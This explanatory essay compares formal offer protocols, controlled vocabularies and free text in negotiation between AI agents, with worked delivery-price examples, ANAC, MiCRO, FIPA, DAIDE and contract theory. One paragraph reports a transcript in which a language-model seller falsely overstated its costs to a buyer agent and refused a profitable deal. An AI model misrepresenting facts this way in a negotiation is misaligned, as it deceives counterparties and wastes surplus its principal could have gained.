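# Structured Offers and Free Text in Enforceable Negotiation Between AI Agents

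## What an enforceable negotiation needs

Automated negotiation is bargaining between computer programs, called agents, that make and answer proposals on behalf of people or firms. It has been used in e-commerce and power distribution, according to a literature review, *The current state of automated negotiation theory* (Vente, Kimmig and colleagues, 2020). *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information* (Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues, 2026) describes the systems that preceded large language models as structured and language-free, so an agent could name a price but not give a reason for it.

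An agent that runs on a language model can write whatever a person can, and its designer has to choose how much of this to allow. The designer can restrict the agent to a form with blanks for price and date, let it write freely, or do something in between. The choice may change the price the parties reach. It also affects whether anyone can say that the parties made a deal, and whether an outsider could tell if one of them broke it.

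### Issues, offers and surplus

A buyer and a seller might have two matters to settle, the price and the delivery date. The literature calls each matter an issue, and each issue has a list of possible values. In this example, the delivery date can be one week or three weeks away, and the price can be any whole number from 1 to 150. The outcome space is the set of all possible deals, each with one value for every issue. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* (2025) writes it as the product of the lists, Ω = D₁ × D₂ × … × Dₘ, which gives 150 × 2 = 300 deals here. A formal offer specifies exactly one of these deals in a format that a program can read without interpretation.

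A utility function gives each deal a number for how much a party likes it. The buyer values the goods at 100 if they arrive in one week and at 85 if they arrive in three. The seller's cost is 65 for one week and 60 for three. The buyer's utility is its value minus the price, and the seller's is the price minus its cost. Each party has a reservation value, the worst deal it would still prefer to no deal. The buyer will pay up to 100 for delivery in one week and the seller will take no less than 65, so any price in between leaves both better off. The range for delivery in three weeks is 60 to 85.

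When the two utilities are added together, the price cancels out, leaving the surplus, which is the total gain from the deal. The surplus is 100 − 65 = 35 for one-week delivery and 85 − 60 = 25 for three-week delivery. The price only determines how the parties split it. Efficiency is the share of the largest possible surplus that the parties obtain, so a three-week deal has an efficiency of 25/35, or about 71 per cent, whatever the price. Moving from three-week delivery at a price of 70 to one-week delivery at a price of 80 would make both parties better off, raising the buyer's utility from 15 to 20 and the seller's from 10 to 15.

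Negotiation is difficult because neither side can see the other's limits. *PieArena* (Zhu, Cui and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that adapts exercises from business-school courses, describes negotiation as an interactive search for an agreement that all parties prefer to walking away. Such an agreement may not exist. Bergemann and colleagues draw their buyers' and sellers' limits at random, and in about 35 per cent of cases no price suits both. The right result in those cases is no deal, so a high rate of agreement does not by itself show that a negotiation design works.

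The protocol determines who may send which message and when, and which messages create an agreement. The standard protocol is alternating offers, in which each party in turn accepts the last offer, makes a counter-offer or leaves. In many models, every payoff also shrinks as time passes, so haggling reduces the surplus.

### Talk and commitment

Anything an agent says beyond its formal offers is usually cheap talk, which Farrell (1987), in *Cheap Talk, Coordination, and Entry*, defines as "costless, nonbinding, nonverifiable communication". Farrell showed that cheap talk can help firms coordinate when they are deciding whether to enter a market with room for only one of them, though never completely if their interests conflict even a little. Farrell and Rabin (1996), in *Cheap Talk*, argue that such talk does not generally lead to efficient results but can sometimes be believed.

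Whether an agent's messages are truthful depends largely on what it gains from lying. A buyer who writes that it cares more about the date than about a few units of price has a fair reason to be truthful, since the hint helps the seller find the better deal. A seller who writes about its costs has a strong reason to overstate them. *Who Should Know What?* (2026) reproduces a session between a GPT-5.1 buyer and a Claude Sonnet 5 seller that contains a false claim about cost. The seller's true cost was 22.4, below all three of the buyer's offers. The seller still rejected a final price of 26, which would have given it 3.6 and the buyer 0.6. The session ended without a trade, and the agents lost the combined surplus of 4.2. A single transcript can't show how often this happens.

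Unlike talk, a binding agreement removes options. In *Negotiation and honesty in artificial intelligence methods for the board game of Diplomacy*, Kramár, Eccles and colleagues (2022) treat a contract between agents as a pair of restrictions, one on the actions each party may still take. A seller that has committed to delivering within one week can no longer choose slower shipping. Inside a simulation, the programmer can impose the restriction directly, but anywhere else, something has to enforce it.

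### Recognisable, checkable, backed

"Enforceable" covers three separate requirements, and a negotiation can meet any one of them while failing the others.

An agreement has to be recognisable, meaning that nobody can dispute whether the parties made a deal or what the deal was. This is hard to ensure in free conversation, where, as Bergemann and colleagues point out, a price may be a binding offer, a hypothetical or a reference to market data. If the buyer writes "could you do 80?" and the seller answers "80 might work if we move quickly", a reader can argue either way about whether they have agreed a sale. A separate accept button prevents this dispute.

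An outsider, such as a court, an arbitrator or another program, must also be able to tell whether the parties kept the agreement. The court in *Stenehjem v. Kyn Jin Cho* relied on a test from the Restatement (Second) of Contracts, an influential summary of American contract law, under which terms are certain enough if they let a court identify a breach and choose a remedy. The court also noted that courts should try to give effect to what the parties intended where fairness requires it. A human judge can therefore enforce some vague terms, but a program that releases payment when a condition is met can't interpret them in this way.

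A contract term can be checked only if its wording is precise and somebody can observe the relevant facts. *Contributions of Oliver Hart and Bengt Holmström to Contract Theory* mentions actions that nobody can observe and actions that the parties cannot describe and verify to a third party. A carrier's records will show whether goods arrived within seven days, but few records will show whether the seller packed them with care, even if the contract has a field for it.

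Last, an agreement has to be backed, meaning that something must prevent breach or leave the party that breaches it worse off. The textbook device in the article on Hart and Holmström is a penalty high enough that everyone honours the terms. In the delivery example, a seller that has promised one week saves 5 by shipping slowly, so a penalty above 5 is enough to deter it if the delay is always detected. Weaker checking requires a larger penalty. If the outsider catches the delay only half the time, the penalty has to exceed 10.

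The other route is to prevent agents from breaking their promises. *Agent Madoff* (2019) describes a program for a negotiation competition whose rules require every agent to obey the deals it has made. Neither route helps when a party cannot do what it promised, so an agreement that is clear and easy to check can still fail. In *TradeWar* (2026), a benchmark in which agents playing countries negotiate trade agreements, the agents look back after a quarter and ask, among other things, whether the counterpart was unable to deliver the supply it had promised.

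The message format directly affects only the first two requirements. A date field settles what the seller promised and in what units. The form can also include a field for the size of the penalty, and a formal agreement makes a penalty easier to attach because a program can read the condition that triggers it. But whatever the format, someone outside the conversation must still hold a deposit or be able to collect a fine.

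### Four channels, from narrow to wide

The narrowest design allows only numeric offers. An agent can propose a deal, accept one or leave, and it can convey anything else only through the pattern of its offers. Vente and colleagues call this proposal-based negotiation, and the long-running automated negotiation competitions use it.

A controlled vocabulary adds a fixed list of message types and terms with defined meanings. Vente and colleagues contrast a message such as "propose(yes,yes,no,4,3,no)" with one such as "assert(isAlly,A,B)". An agent only has to work out the utility of the proposal, but it has to decide whether to believe the assertion and then reason about what follows. The best-known standard, FIPA ACL, supplies a common protocol but not the vocabulary of the subject matter, so a designer who adopts it still has to write the list of terms. *Agent Madoff* has a much smaller vocabulary,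 in which messages are formal records of the moves that one player asks of another.

In a two-channel design, agents write free messages alongside a separate formal offer field, and only the field can create an agreement. In Bergemann and colleagues' version, agents use one software command to make an offer, another to accept or reject the opponent's offer, and a third to send a message in ordinary language. They may issue up to three commands per turn. *When LLM Agents Negotiate* (2026) also uses two channels for supply-chain bargaining, combining natural-language messages with formal offer fields that "preserve machine-checkable contracts".

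Free text alone is the least restrictive design. The agreement is whatever the parties wrote, and someone has to read the text to determine the terms. Experiments with language models rarely rely on free text alone, because the experimenters need numbers to score. In *PieArena*, the negotiators exchange free-text messages for up to six rounds. Language-model agents then each output the agreed terms in a structured format, while sessions with human players end with an explicit accept-or-reject step. Because a form records the result of the bargaining, *PieArena* is close to the two-channel designs for enforcement purposes.

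### A missing field and a vague promise

The delivery example shows what can go wrong at either end of this range. Suppose the buyer could also commit to a repeat order next season. The order is worth 12 to the seller and costs the buyer 4 in lost flexibility, so including it would raise the total surplus by 8, to 43. At a price of 72 with delivery in one week and the repeat order, the buyer gets 24 and the seller 19. Both do better than at 80 without the repeat order.

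The form has fields for price and date but none for a repeat order. A buyer that offers 72 through the form looks like any other buyer who wants a discount, and the seller can't learn what it might get in return. The best the pair can do is 35, which is 8 less than they could reach with a repeat order. An evaluator can easily overlook this loss, because efficiency computed within the form's own outcome space will be 100 per cent. A designer who had thought of repeat orders beforehand could have added a yes-or-no field, but this would have doubled the outcome space to 600 deals.

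If the agents can write free text, the seller might promise delivery "soon" and the buyer might agree to pay 80. If the goods come in one week, the buyer gets 20 and the seller 15. If they come in three weeks, the buyer gets 5 and the seller 20. The seller therefore gains 5 by taking three weeks, and the buyer loses 15. An arbitrator with the full transcript and the carrier's records would know the day the goods arrived but could not say whether the seller had kept its promise, because the agents never defined "soon".

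| Deal | Buyer | Seller | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price 70, three weeks | 15 | 10 | 25 |
| Price 80, one week | 20 | 15 | 35 |
| Price 72, one week, repeat order placed | 24 | 19 | 43 |
| Price 72, one week, repeat order promised but never placed | 28 | 7 | 35 |
| Price 80, "soon", arrives in three weeks | 5 | 20 | 25 |

The fourth row is a problem for two-channel designs. The buyer can put the price of 72 in the binding field and explain the repeat order in a message, but the message isn't binding. Once it has the discount, the buyer saves 4 by not ordering again, which leaves the seller with 7 instead of the 15 it would have made from the plain deal at 80. A seller that expects this will refuse the discount, and the 8 will still be lost. But 4 is a small temptation, and a buyer that expects to deal with this seller for years may well order again anyway.

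### The rules of Diplomacy

Much of the research on agents that talk and bargain uses the board game Diplomacy, including the work on Cicero, a Meta program that negotiates with human players in ordinary language. Each of the seven players commands a European great power in the period before the First World War, and a player wins by owning 18 of the 34 provinces that count as supply centres. Before each round of moves, the players can talk, including in private. They then write their orders in secret, and all the orders are revealed and carried out simultaneously. Every unit has a strength of one. According to Renegade Game Studios' *Quick Start Rules*, a unit can spend its turn supporting a neighbouring unit's move, which adds one to that move's strength. The supported unit may belong to another player.

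Suppose a French army in Marseilles attacks an English army in Burgundy. The two are equally strong, so the attack fails. If the German army in Munich supports the attack, its strength rises to two and it drives the English out. France has good reason to ask Germany for help, but will learn whether Germany kept its promise only when the players reveal their orders. *Learning to Play No-Press Diplomacy with Best Response Policy Iteration* (2020) stresses that nobody can win without such deals. Yet nothing a player says is binding under the rules. Every player sees the orders, so a promise about next turn's orders is easy to check, but a player who lies constantly risks only running out of allies.

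Researchers play Diplomacy in several versions, which Kramár and colleagues distinguish by the "press", or communication, that each permits. In full Press Diplomacy the players use natural language, in Restricted-Press they use a protocol that computers can process, and in No-Press they cannot communicate directly. The board and the legal moves are the same in every version.

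## The case for formal offers only

In most research on automated negotiation, agents exchange only offers. An offer can't carry a reason or a promise about future deals. Researchers accept this limit because, when every legal message has exactly one meaning, a program can do work that would otherwise need a human reader. It can check whether the parties have a deal, reject moves that break the rules, and compare how much two strategies earn under the same conditions.

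Richer messages make each of these jobs harder. An agent has to judge the other side's arguments and compose its own. In many of the designs that Vente and colleagues review, it also has to revise its beliefs when the other side makes a good point. If one agent loses to another, the cause could be bad bargaining or a misread sentence, and the score alone won't show which.

### Alternating offers for two parties and for several

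Under alternating offers, an acceptance ends the session with a deal, a departure ends it without one, and a counter-offer cancels the offer on the table. Because these are the only moves, economists can prove theorems about the game. In 1982 Ariel Rubinstein analysed the case where both parties know each other's payoffs and every rejected offer multiplies those payoffs by the same factor δ. He showed that rational bargainers agree at once and that the party that moves first gets 1/(1 + δ) of the surplus. In the example of the buyer and seller bargaining over one-week delivery, the surplus is 35. If δ is 0.9 and the seller opens, the seller gets 52.6 per cent of the surplus, which puts the price at about 83. Real agents rarely know each other's payoffs, so this result is more useful as a benchmark than as a forecast.

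*Alternating Offers Protocols for Multilateral Negotiation* (Aydoğan, Festen and colleagues, 2017) extends the protocol to any number of parties. In its stacked alternating offers protocol (SAOP), agents take one turn each per round, in a fixed order. On the first turn of the session, the agent may bid or leave. On every later turn, the agent may accept the most recent bid, replace it with a new one or leave. If any agent leaves, the session ends. A bid becomes a deal when every other agent accepts it in the turns immediately after it.

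In the paper's example, agent 1 bids b₁ and agent 2 counters with b₂. Agent 3 accepts b₂, then agent 1 does too, so b₂ is the deal. If agent 1 had made a new bid instead of accepting, b₂ and agent 3's acceptance would have lapsed. A program can therefore test for a three-party deal by checking whether the last three moves are a bid followed by two acceptances. With two agents, it checks for a bid followed by one acceptance, as in ordinary alternating offers.

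The same paper compares SAOP with a protocol in which all the agents bid and then all vote on every bid. Agents learn more from the votes about what the others would accept, but the process is slower, since a full round with three agents takes 3 bids and 9 votes, compared with 3 turns under SAOP. Aydoğan and colleagues ran 600 three-agent sessions under each protocol, with a three-minute limit and agents that all conceded by the same rule. Total utility was higher under SAOP. The result might not hold for agents that make better use of the votes.

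SAOP also requires everyone to agree. *MOPaC* (2022) proposes a protocol for problems in which some parties can make a deal without the rest.

A formal protocol makes it possible to reject illegal moves, but someone still has to enable the check. NegMAS's *SAOMechanism*, a Python implementation of SAOP, has one option for checking offers and another for enforcing the type of each issue, and both are off by default.

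### Conceding by formula

An agent that can only make offers still has to decide how fast to give ground. The usual starting point is a family of formulas from Faratin, Sierra and Jennings, in *Negotiation Decision Functions for Autonomous Agents*, who developed them for agents that would arrange services between departments of British Telecom and outside suppliers. In the version that researchers at TU Delft wrote into their negotiation software, an agent that starts from its best deal aims at time t for a utility of

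target(t) = P_min + (P_max − P_min) × (1 − t^(1/e)).

Here t runs from 0 at the start to 1 at the deadline, P_max is the utility the agent opens with, and P_min is the least it will settle for. The concession factor e sets the shape of the curve. An agent with e below 1 concedes little until near the deadline. Researchers call this agent Boulware, after a General Electric executive known for take-it-or-leave-it pay offers. An agent with e equal to 1 concedes at a steady rate, and one with e above 1, called a "conceder", makes most of its concessions early. Another file of the TU Delft code treats e = 0 as a special case in which the agent never concedes.

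Suppose the seller opens at 125 for one-week delivery and will go down to its cost of 65. Its price at time t is 65 + 60 × (1 − t^(1/e)). Halfway to the deadline, a Boulware seller with e = 0.5 computes 65 + 60 × (1 − 0.25) = 110.

| Seller's concession factor | Price at t = 0.25 | Price at t = 0.5 | Price at t = 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| e = 0.5 (Boulware) | 121 | 110 | 76 |
| e = 1 (steady) | 110 | 95 | 71 |
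| e = 2 (conceder) | 95 | 83 | 68 |

The conceder's price falls below the buyer's limit of 100 after 17 per cent of the available time, while the Boulware seller's takes 65 per cent. Holding out gets a better price against an opponent that doesn't hold out. A buyer that opens at 40 and rises steadily towards 100 agrees on 82.5 with a steady seller and about 87.5 with a Boulware seller. But if the buyer is also Boulware, the price returns to 82.5, and agreement comes after 84 per cent of the time, compared with 71 per cent when both sides are steady. If payoffs shrink with delay, both sides are then worse off than if they had both conceded steadily.

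The formula gives a target utility, and more than one deal may meet it. At a target of 30, the seller gets the same utility from a price of 95 with one-week delivery as from 90 with three-week delivery, but the buyer gains 5 from the first deal and loses 5 on the second. A seller that could guess the buyer's preference would offer the faster delivery and improve its chance of a deal without lowering its own utility.

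### The Automated Negotiating Agents Competition

Researchers have been testing such agents against each other since 2010 in the yearly Automated Negotiating Agents Competition (ANAC). Entrants submit programs, and the organisers run them in round-robin tournaments with fixed protocols and deadlines. Each program knows its own utility function but not its opponent's. The competition developed alongside GENIUS, a software platform that supplies the protocol, the clock and the scenarios. *Automated Configuration of Negotiation Strategies* (Renting, Hoos and Jonker, 2020) reports that more than 100 agents and scenarios are available for research. Researchers can therefore test a new strategy against past winners, which would be much harder if those winners had bargained in prose.

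An agent's score is traditionally its average utility over all its sessions. Organisers and researchers also look at how often agents agree, the sum of both parties' utilities, and how far a deal is from a fair split.

*An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* (2022) describes how the task has changed. From 2010 to 2012, two agents bargained with linear utilities, meaning that each agent scored every issue separately and added up the weighted scores. In 2013, agents could learn from earlier sessions. The 2014 competition used very large, non-linear scenarios, in which the value of one term can depend on another. From 2015, three agents bargained together under SAOP. In 2019, the main contest returned to two agents, which had only partial information about their own side's preferences. Separate leagues since 2017 have covered Diplomacy, supply chains and the party game Werewolves.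 ANAC (2026) expects to run leagues in 2027 for agent-to-agent bargaining, supply chains, and bargaining between agents and people, in which agents may add text to their offers.

Much of what entrants learned concerns timing, because an agent that accepts too early gets a poor deal and one that waits too long may get no deal. *Effective Acceptance Conditions in Real time Automated Negotiation* reports that in 2010 the agents with simple rules for accepting an offer ranked lowest, while agents that considered both the time left and the offer's utility did better.

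Entrants also learned to infer preferences from offers. One common method counts how often each value appears in the opponent's bids. If a buyer raises its price five times and asks for one-week delivery every time, the seller can infer that the buyer cares about the delivery date, even if the buyer never says so. Renting and colleagues use such a frequency model, and cite an earlier analysis that found it performs quite close to a perfect model. Other agents try to predict how far the opponent will concede, and then refuse anything worse.

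Such prediction works well against an opponent that follows a fixed concession curve. But *An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* points out that when all the other agents adapt, the best reply is to make high demands and wait for them to give way. The ranking therefore depends on which other agents have entered, and Renting and colleagues start from the view that no single strategy is best in every setting.

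Their own solution was to let a program choose the strategy. The program searched for good values for an agent's settings, including e, using 20 opponents and 56 scenarios. In a tournament against past competitors, the tuned agent earned 5.1 per cent more than the next-best agent. Formal offers had made the comparison exact, but without the tuned agent, the leading hand-built agents were nearly tied, with the winner ahead by 0.012 per cent.

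### What MiCRO showed about the scenarios

*An Analysis of the Linear Bilateral ANAC Domains* introduced a much simpler strategy called MiCRO, short for "Minimal Concession in Reply to new Offers", which raised doubts about what the tournaments had measured. MiCRO does not model the opponent, use machine learning or follow a concession formula.

Before the session, MiCRO ranks every possible deal from best to worst for itself. On its turn, it counts the different offers it has made, m, and the different offers it has received, n. If m is no greater than n, it proposes the next deal on its list. Otherwise it repeats one of its old offers at random, so an opponent that stops making new offers gets no further concessions. MiCRO accepts an offer that is at least as good as the worst one it is currently willing to make, and never goes below its reservation value.

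The delivery example shows why formal offers alone can be enough. The seller starts with its favourite deal, a price of 150 for three-week delivery, and the buyer starts with a price of 1 for one-week delivery. If both use MiCRO, each moves down its own list one place at a time. After roughly 145 offers each, they agree on one-week delivery at a price of 80 or 81. This is the efficient delivery date and a fairly even split, although neither agent knew anything about the other's preferences.

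MiCRO outperformed the strongest entrants from 2012, 2013, 2018 and 2019. The paper concludes that researchers should stop using the small linear scenarios as their default test, because an agent can do well in them without opponent modelling. It recommends harder tests, such as Diplomacy or the non-linear scenarios of 2014, and does not conclude that opponent modelling is useless. The smallest of the 2014 scenarios have 10 issues with 10 values each, which gives 10¹⁰ possible proposals according to *MCTS-based Automated Negotiation Agent* (2019). An agent that made a thousand offers a second for three minutes would make only 180,000, so working through a complete list is no longer practical.

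Later results are more mixed than the first, though still awkward for the field. *MiCRO for Multilateral Negotiations* reports that MiCRO finished 9th of 19 in the 2022 competition and 2nd of 15 in 2023. A later analysis nevertheless ranked it the best entrant of 2022 because it formed the best equilibrium, in which nobody gains by switching to another submitted agent. Average utility weights results against weak and strong opponents equally, whereas the equilibrium analysis identifies which agents people would keep using. The 2025 paper also adapts MiCRO to several parties. Its agent concedes only when it has made no more distinct offers than its slowest opponent, and acceptances count as offers so that the agents don't get stuck. This version beat the winners of 2015, 2017 and 2018.

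MiCRO both supports and weakens the case for formal offers. Advocates of a precise format promise that others can check the results, and anyone can rerun the old tournaments and find that they were too easy. But many of the competition's successes with offers alone came from scenarios in which there was little to communicate.

### Controlled vocabularies

Some designers want agents to express more than offers in messages that a program can still interpret. One of the oldest attempts is the Contract Net protocol, which Reid G. Smith introduced in 1980 to share tasks among computers. A manager sends a call for proposals to possible contractors. Each contractor replies with a proposal or declines, and the manager accepts one proposal and rejects the others. The winner later reports that it has finished the task, or sends a cancellation if it can't.

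In the original version, cancelling costs the contractor nothing, so a selfish contractor could bid for every job and carry out only the most profitable ones. In 1995, Tuomas Sandholm and Victor Lesser proposed an extension in which the parties set in advance what a contractor pays for backing out. Similarly, the contracts used by the British Telecom agents of Faratin and colleagues had a field for the penalty the supplier owes for each violation.

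The Foundation for Intelligent Physical Agents (FIPA) built a general language on this basis. Every message in its agent communication language names one of 22 acts, such as *propose*, *accept-proposal*, *inform* or *refuse*. Other fields identify the sender, the receiver, the conversation and the vocabulary of the content. A program can therefore identify an *accept-proposal* without reading the content.

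FIPA leaves the list of subject terms to the designer, and Diplomacy programmers wrote one for their game. The Diplomacy AI Development Environment (DAIDE), a volunteer project of the early 2000s, uses three-letter codes and a strict grammar. A French player who wants the German army in Munich to support an attack from Marseilles on Burgundy sends `PRP (XDO ((GER AMY MUN) SUP (FRA AMY MAR) MTO BUR))`, in which `PRP` marks a proposal and `XDO` an order to carry out. Germany can reply with `YES` or `REJ`, or with `BWX`, which roughly means that it declines to answer.

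DAIDE grades its vocabulary by level, and each game sets the highest level allowed. At level 0 the programs can't talk. Level 10 covers peace and alliances, level 20 adds proposals for particular orders, and level 40 lets players divide up the supply centres. Level 100 adds conditional deals, and level 130 adds explanations. A programmer can start with a few codes and add more later, and a researcher can test whether an extra level helps by changing only the level. Even at the highest of these levels, a `YES` isn't binding, because nothing players say in Diplomacy is.

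### Beliefs or public commitments

A fixed list of message types does not settle what each type means. FIPA defined its message types by what the sender believes and intends. An agent that sends *inform* must believe the statement, must not think that the receiver already has a view on it, and must intend the receiver to believe it. An agent that sends *propose* indicates that it will intend to carry out the action once the receiver agrees and any conditions hold.

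In the late 1990s the computer scientists Michael Wooldridge and Munindar Singh objected that nobody outside the agent can check such conditions. Suppose a seller proposes one-week delivery at 80 while planning to ship slowly. By FIPA's definition it has misused the message, but the log looks the same as an honest seller's. An outsider would need to inspect the program, and even then might not find anything that clearly counts as a belief. Language models make this harder, because people would first have to agree on which internal states count as intentions.

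Defining messages by beliefs can be useful when one firm builds all the agents, because its engineers can make sure that an agent sends *inform* only for facts in its own database, and the receiver can plan on that basis. The objection matters most between competitors, who have reasons to mislead each other and won't disclose their code.

Singh instead proposed defining messages by the public commitments they create. Researchers often write a commitment as C(debtor, creditor, condition, result). When the seller offers one-week delivery at 80, the message creates C(seller, buyer, buyer pays 80, goods arrive within seven days), whatever the seller privately intends. Once the buyer pays, the seller owes the delivery unconditionally. The seller keeps the commitment if the carrier records arrival within seven days and breaks it if the goods arrive later. A program can work out the commitment's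 status at any time from the messages, the payment record and the carrier's record.

This answer is convincing for promises about observable actions, but less so for statements of fact. A seller can publicly commit to the claim that its costs are 70, but someone still has to see its accounts to verify it. A record of a broken commitment also doesn't compensate the buyer. Formal offers need fewer of these commitments and checks, since under SAOP an acceptance creates the deal regardless of what either agent believes, and what remains is whether the parties keep it.

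### Typed messages for language models

The same ideas have returned in work on agents that run on language models. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) recommends a message format with eight types, including *propose*, *accept* and *reject*, and a field that links a reply to an earlier message. The content is ordinary language, with an optional structured part. A program can detect that one agent accepted another's proposal, but if the proposal was for "delivery soon", the acceptance is just as vague about when delivery is due.

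Lorenzoni, Alencar and Cowan (2026) go further in *LLM-X* and check the contents of each message. Their system carries calls for proposals, offers, acceptances and rejections, as in Contract Net, and a gateway checks each message against a schema, a formal description of the fields it must contain. They ran it with 5, 9 and 12 contractors, and with 12 the average delay in the short runs was about 4 to 7 milliseconds. The agents were Python scripts, so the tests show that the message system can handle the traffic but reveal little about whether language models would fill in the fields correctly. Under the loosest policy, the rounds ended after the last offer without any explicit acceptance.

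In *Do LLM Agents Negotiate Rationally?*, Albayaydh and Zhao (2026) propose a bargaining protocol for Agent2Agent (A2A), a standard Google announced in 2025 for passing tasks and messages between agents. A2A specifies how agents find each other and exchange data but has no rules for bargaining. Their schema adds three message types.

| Message | Required fields |
|---|---|
| Offer | Task, turn number, share of each issue that the sender would take, last permitted turn |
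| Accept | Task, turn number, reference to the offer accepted |
| Reject and exit | Task, turn number, reason code |

The reference in the accept message identifies exactly which of several offers became the deal. The fields come with four invariants, rules that must hold throughout the session. Two of them require that each offer's turn number be one higher than the previous message's and that nobody change the deadline after the start. A program can check both by comparing numbers.

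The other two rules need more work. One requires that, for each issue, the shares in both agents' most recent proposals add up to no more than 1. Read literally, this forbids ordinary disagreement. If each agent asks for 60 per cent of an item, the total is 1.2 and the second offer is illegal, even though bargaining is supposed to resolve such opening disagreements. It would make more sense to apply the limit to the two parties' shares within a single proposal.

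The last rule bars an agent from making an offer strictly worse for itself two turns in a row without giving a reason code. A seller that follows a concession formula does this constantly, but the required fields of an offer don't include a reason code. Whether one deal is worse than another may also depend on the agent's private values, which brings back the old objection to meanings that an outsider can't check. The design makes the problem less serious in practice, because the checking program sends back messages that break a hard rule but only flags an apparently harmful concession and forwards it.

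Albayaydh and Zhao tested the approach on two small language models from Meta's Llama family, with 30 sessions per model in each condition. Two agents divided two goods, with 100 units of each. Agent 1 valued the first good at 2 per unit and the second at 1, and agent 2 had the opposite values. Giving each agent all of its preferred good yields a total value of 400, while an even split yields 300.

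With typed messages, every session ended in a recorded agreement. In free conversation, the recorded rates were 90 per cent for one model and 93.3 per cent for the other. A later reading of the three apparent failures in the 90 per cent group found that the agents had agreed in two of them, but the program that searched the text for an acceptance had missed it. In one of these, an agent had called the division "the agreed-upon allocation" without using the required word ACCEPT. In the third, an agent added ACCEPT to its own counter-offer. Typed messages therefore did better partly because the agents reached agreement slightly more often, and partly because a program could recognise their agreements.

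The checking program had a smaller effect. With it switched on, the standard deviation of efficiency fell from 0.152 to 0.083 for the smaller model and from 0.066 to 0.058 for the larger. The second drop is slight for 30 sessions. In a separate task, three agents, all using a strict structured format, had to agree on how to assign five jobs, and only 1 of 24 sessions succeeded. The authors suspect that six rounds were too few for small models to agree on the same assignment, but they had kept no transcripts to confirm it.

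The link to A2A is still a proposal to make the schemas an official extension. The sample code in the paper passes messages between two model calls inside one Python program, and it applies the check only to the first agent's messages. The authors did not test sessions in which the two sides run on different models, which firms bargaining over A2A would normally face.

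## The case for open natural language

An offer can only select a deal that the designer listed before the session. Two agents that exchange only offers may divide what is on the list very well, but they can't add to it. *Deal or No Deal?* (Lewis, Yarats and colleagues, 2017) distinguishes its agents from earlier ones by having them communicate in "unrestricted natural language, rather than pre-specified symbolic actions".

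With language, a negotiator can raise an issue nobody listed, ask why the other side wants something, explain a refusal, make a conditional promise, and clear up a misunderstanding. In the delivery example, suppose the buyer and seller can write to each other, and the buyer asks for a price of 72. The seller refuses and asks why the buyer needs the discount. The buyer answers that its budget is tight this season, but it expects to buy again next season. The seller replies that it would accept 72 if the buyer committed to that second order. They have found the repeat order that the form had no field for, and both do better than they would at a price of 80 with no repeat order.

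Neither side had to know what the repeat order was worth to the other, and the seller didn't have to think of it before asking its question. The seller's explanation for its refusal also matters, because if it had rejected 72 through the form, the buyer couldn't have told whether the price was below the seller's cost or the seller was just holding out. Studying the other side's bids doesn't help, because no bid can mention the repeat order.

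Agents can also misunderstand each other when an offer is well formed. If the offer promises delivery in "one week," the buyer may count from the day it orders and the seller from the day the payment clears. Both can accept the term in good faith and then disagree about whether the goods are late. Either agent could have prevented the dispute by asking when the week starts, though a better definition of the field would also have prevented it.

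### Contracts with gaps

The argument has a more general version in contract theory. In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) describe a complete contingent contract as an enforceable agreement that fixes the reward for every action in every state of the world. They are interested in why AI designers can't specify everything they want from a system, but they begin with why people can't write complete contracts with each other.

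One of their examples is a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The contract looks complete and would fit easily into a form. But the parties probably didn't mean to require delivery after a hurricane had wiped out the crop, or payment for rotten peas.

Some gaps in a contract exist because nobody thought of the event, and others because drafting a term for it would have cost more than the term was worth. Parties may also omit a term because the event is impossible to observe or too expensive to prove to a court. They may leave a gap on purpose because they expect to know more later, when they can renegotiate or let an adjudicator decide. A party may also avoid asking for a term because the request could reveal what it knows. For example, a seller that insists on a clause about port strikes signals to the buyer that it expects one.

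*Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (2025) applies the same theory to language models and concludes that complete contracts are infeasible for AI systems, partly because there are too many possible outcomes to specify.

If every contract has gaps, a record of the conversation can help whoever has to fill them. Suppose the buyer wrote that it needed the goods for a trade fair on the ninth day, and a storm then makes delivery within seven days impossible. An arbitrator who reads the transcript can see that arrival on the eighth day would still serve the buyer and that arrival on the tenth would be useless. With only "one week, 80" to read, the arbitrator can find that the seller was late but has little basis for deciding what it should have done instead. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield stress that human contracts work because institutions such as law and culture supply the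 missing terms. Stated purposes help those institutions decide what the terms should be.

More text also gives the parties more to argue about. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that disputes and court errors can become more likely as a contract grows more complex, which is one reason people leave terms out. A party that expects a dispute can fill the transcript with statements of purpose that favor its side. The argument for free text also depends on someone interpreting it, so it has little force when a program releases the payment automatically, unless the parties have agreed on a person who can reverse the payment.

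### What it costs to extend the form

Adding a field is a good way to fix any single omission. A yes-or-no field for the repeat order would let the two agents reach the better deal without writing any text, and the Diplomacy programmers extended DAIDE's vocabulary in much this way, one level at a time. But each addition has drawbacks, some of which affect people who will never use it.

The outcome space grows quickly as fields are added. Ten more yes-or-no fields would increase the number of possible deals in the delivery example from 300 to 307,200, which would make a strategy like MiCRO much less practical.

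Each agent also needs a value for the new term, so its owner has to say what a repeat order is worth, and whether it is worth as much when the first delivery takes three weeks. Both sides have to agree on a definition of the term. A field marked "repeat order: yes" needs four more fields to specify the quantity, the price, the last date for placing the order and what happens if the buyer cancels it. Finally, someone has to be able to check whether the buyer placed the order.

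Free text removes only some of these difficulties. The agent still has to work out what the order is worth, and an outsider still has to observe whether it arrived. A sentence such as "we'll order again next season" leaves the terms to be defined later. But free text does save designers from creating fields for hundreds of terms that most pairs of agents would never use. It also lets agents add a missing term during the session, whereas a designer who learns of a missing field afterwards can help only the next buyer and seller.

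Whether a structured form is worth designing depends on how similar the deals are. A firm that buys the same part every week can reuse a good form for thousands of orders. For a one-off sale with unusual conditions, most of the design work would be wasted, and the designer would probably leave out the condition that mattered.

### Written and pre-written promises

Economists have tested whether people keep agreements better when they can choose their own words. In *Promises and Partnership* (2006), Gary Charness and Martin Dufwenberg used a game in which player A decides whether to trust player B. If A doesn't trust B, each receives $5. If A does and B cooperates, B receives $10 and A has a five-in-six chance of $12. If A does and B doesn't cooperate, B receives $14 and A receives nothing. B therefore gains $4 by not cooperating, much as the buyer saves 4 by never placing the repeat order.

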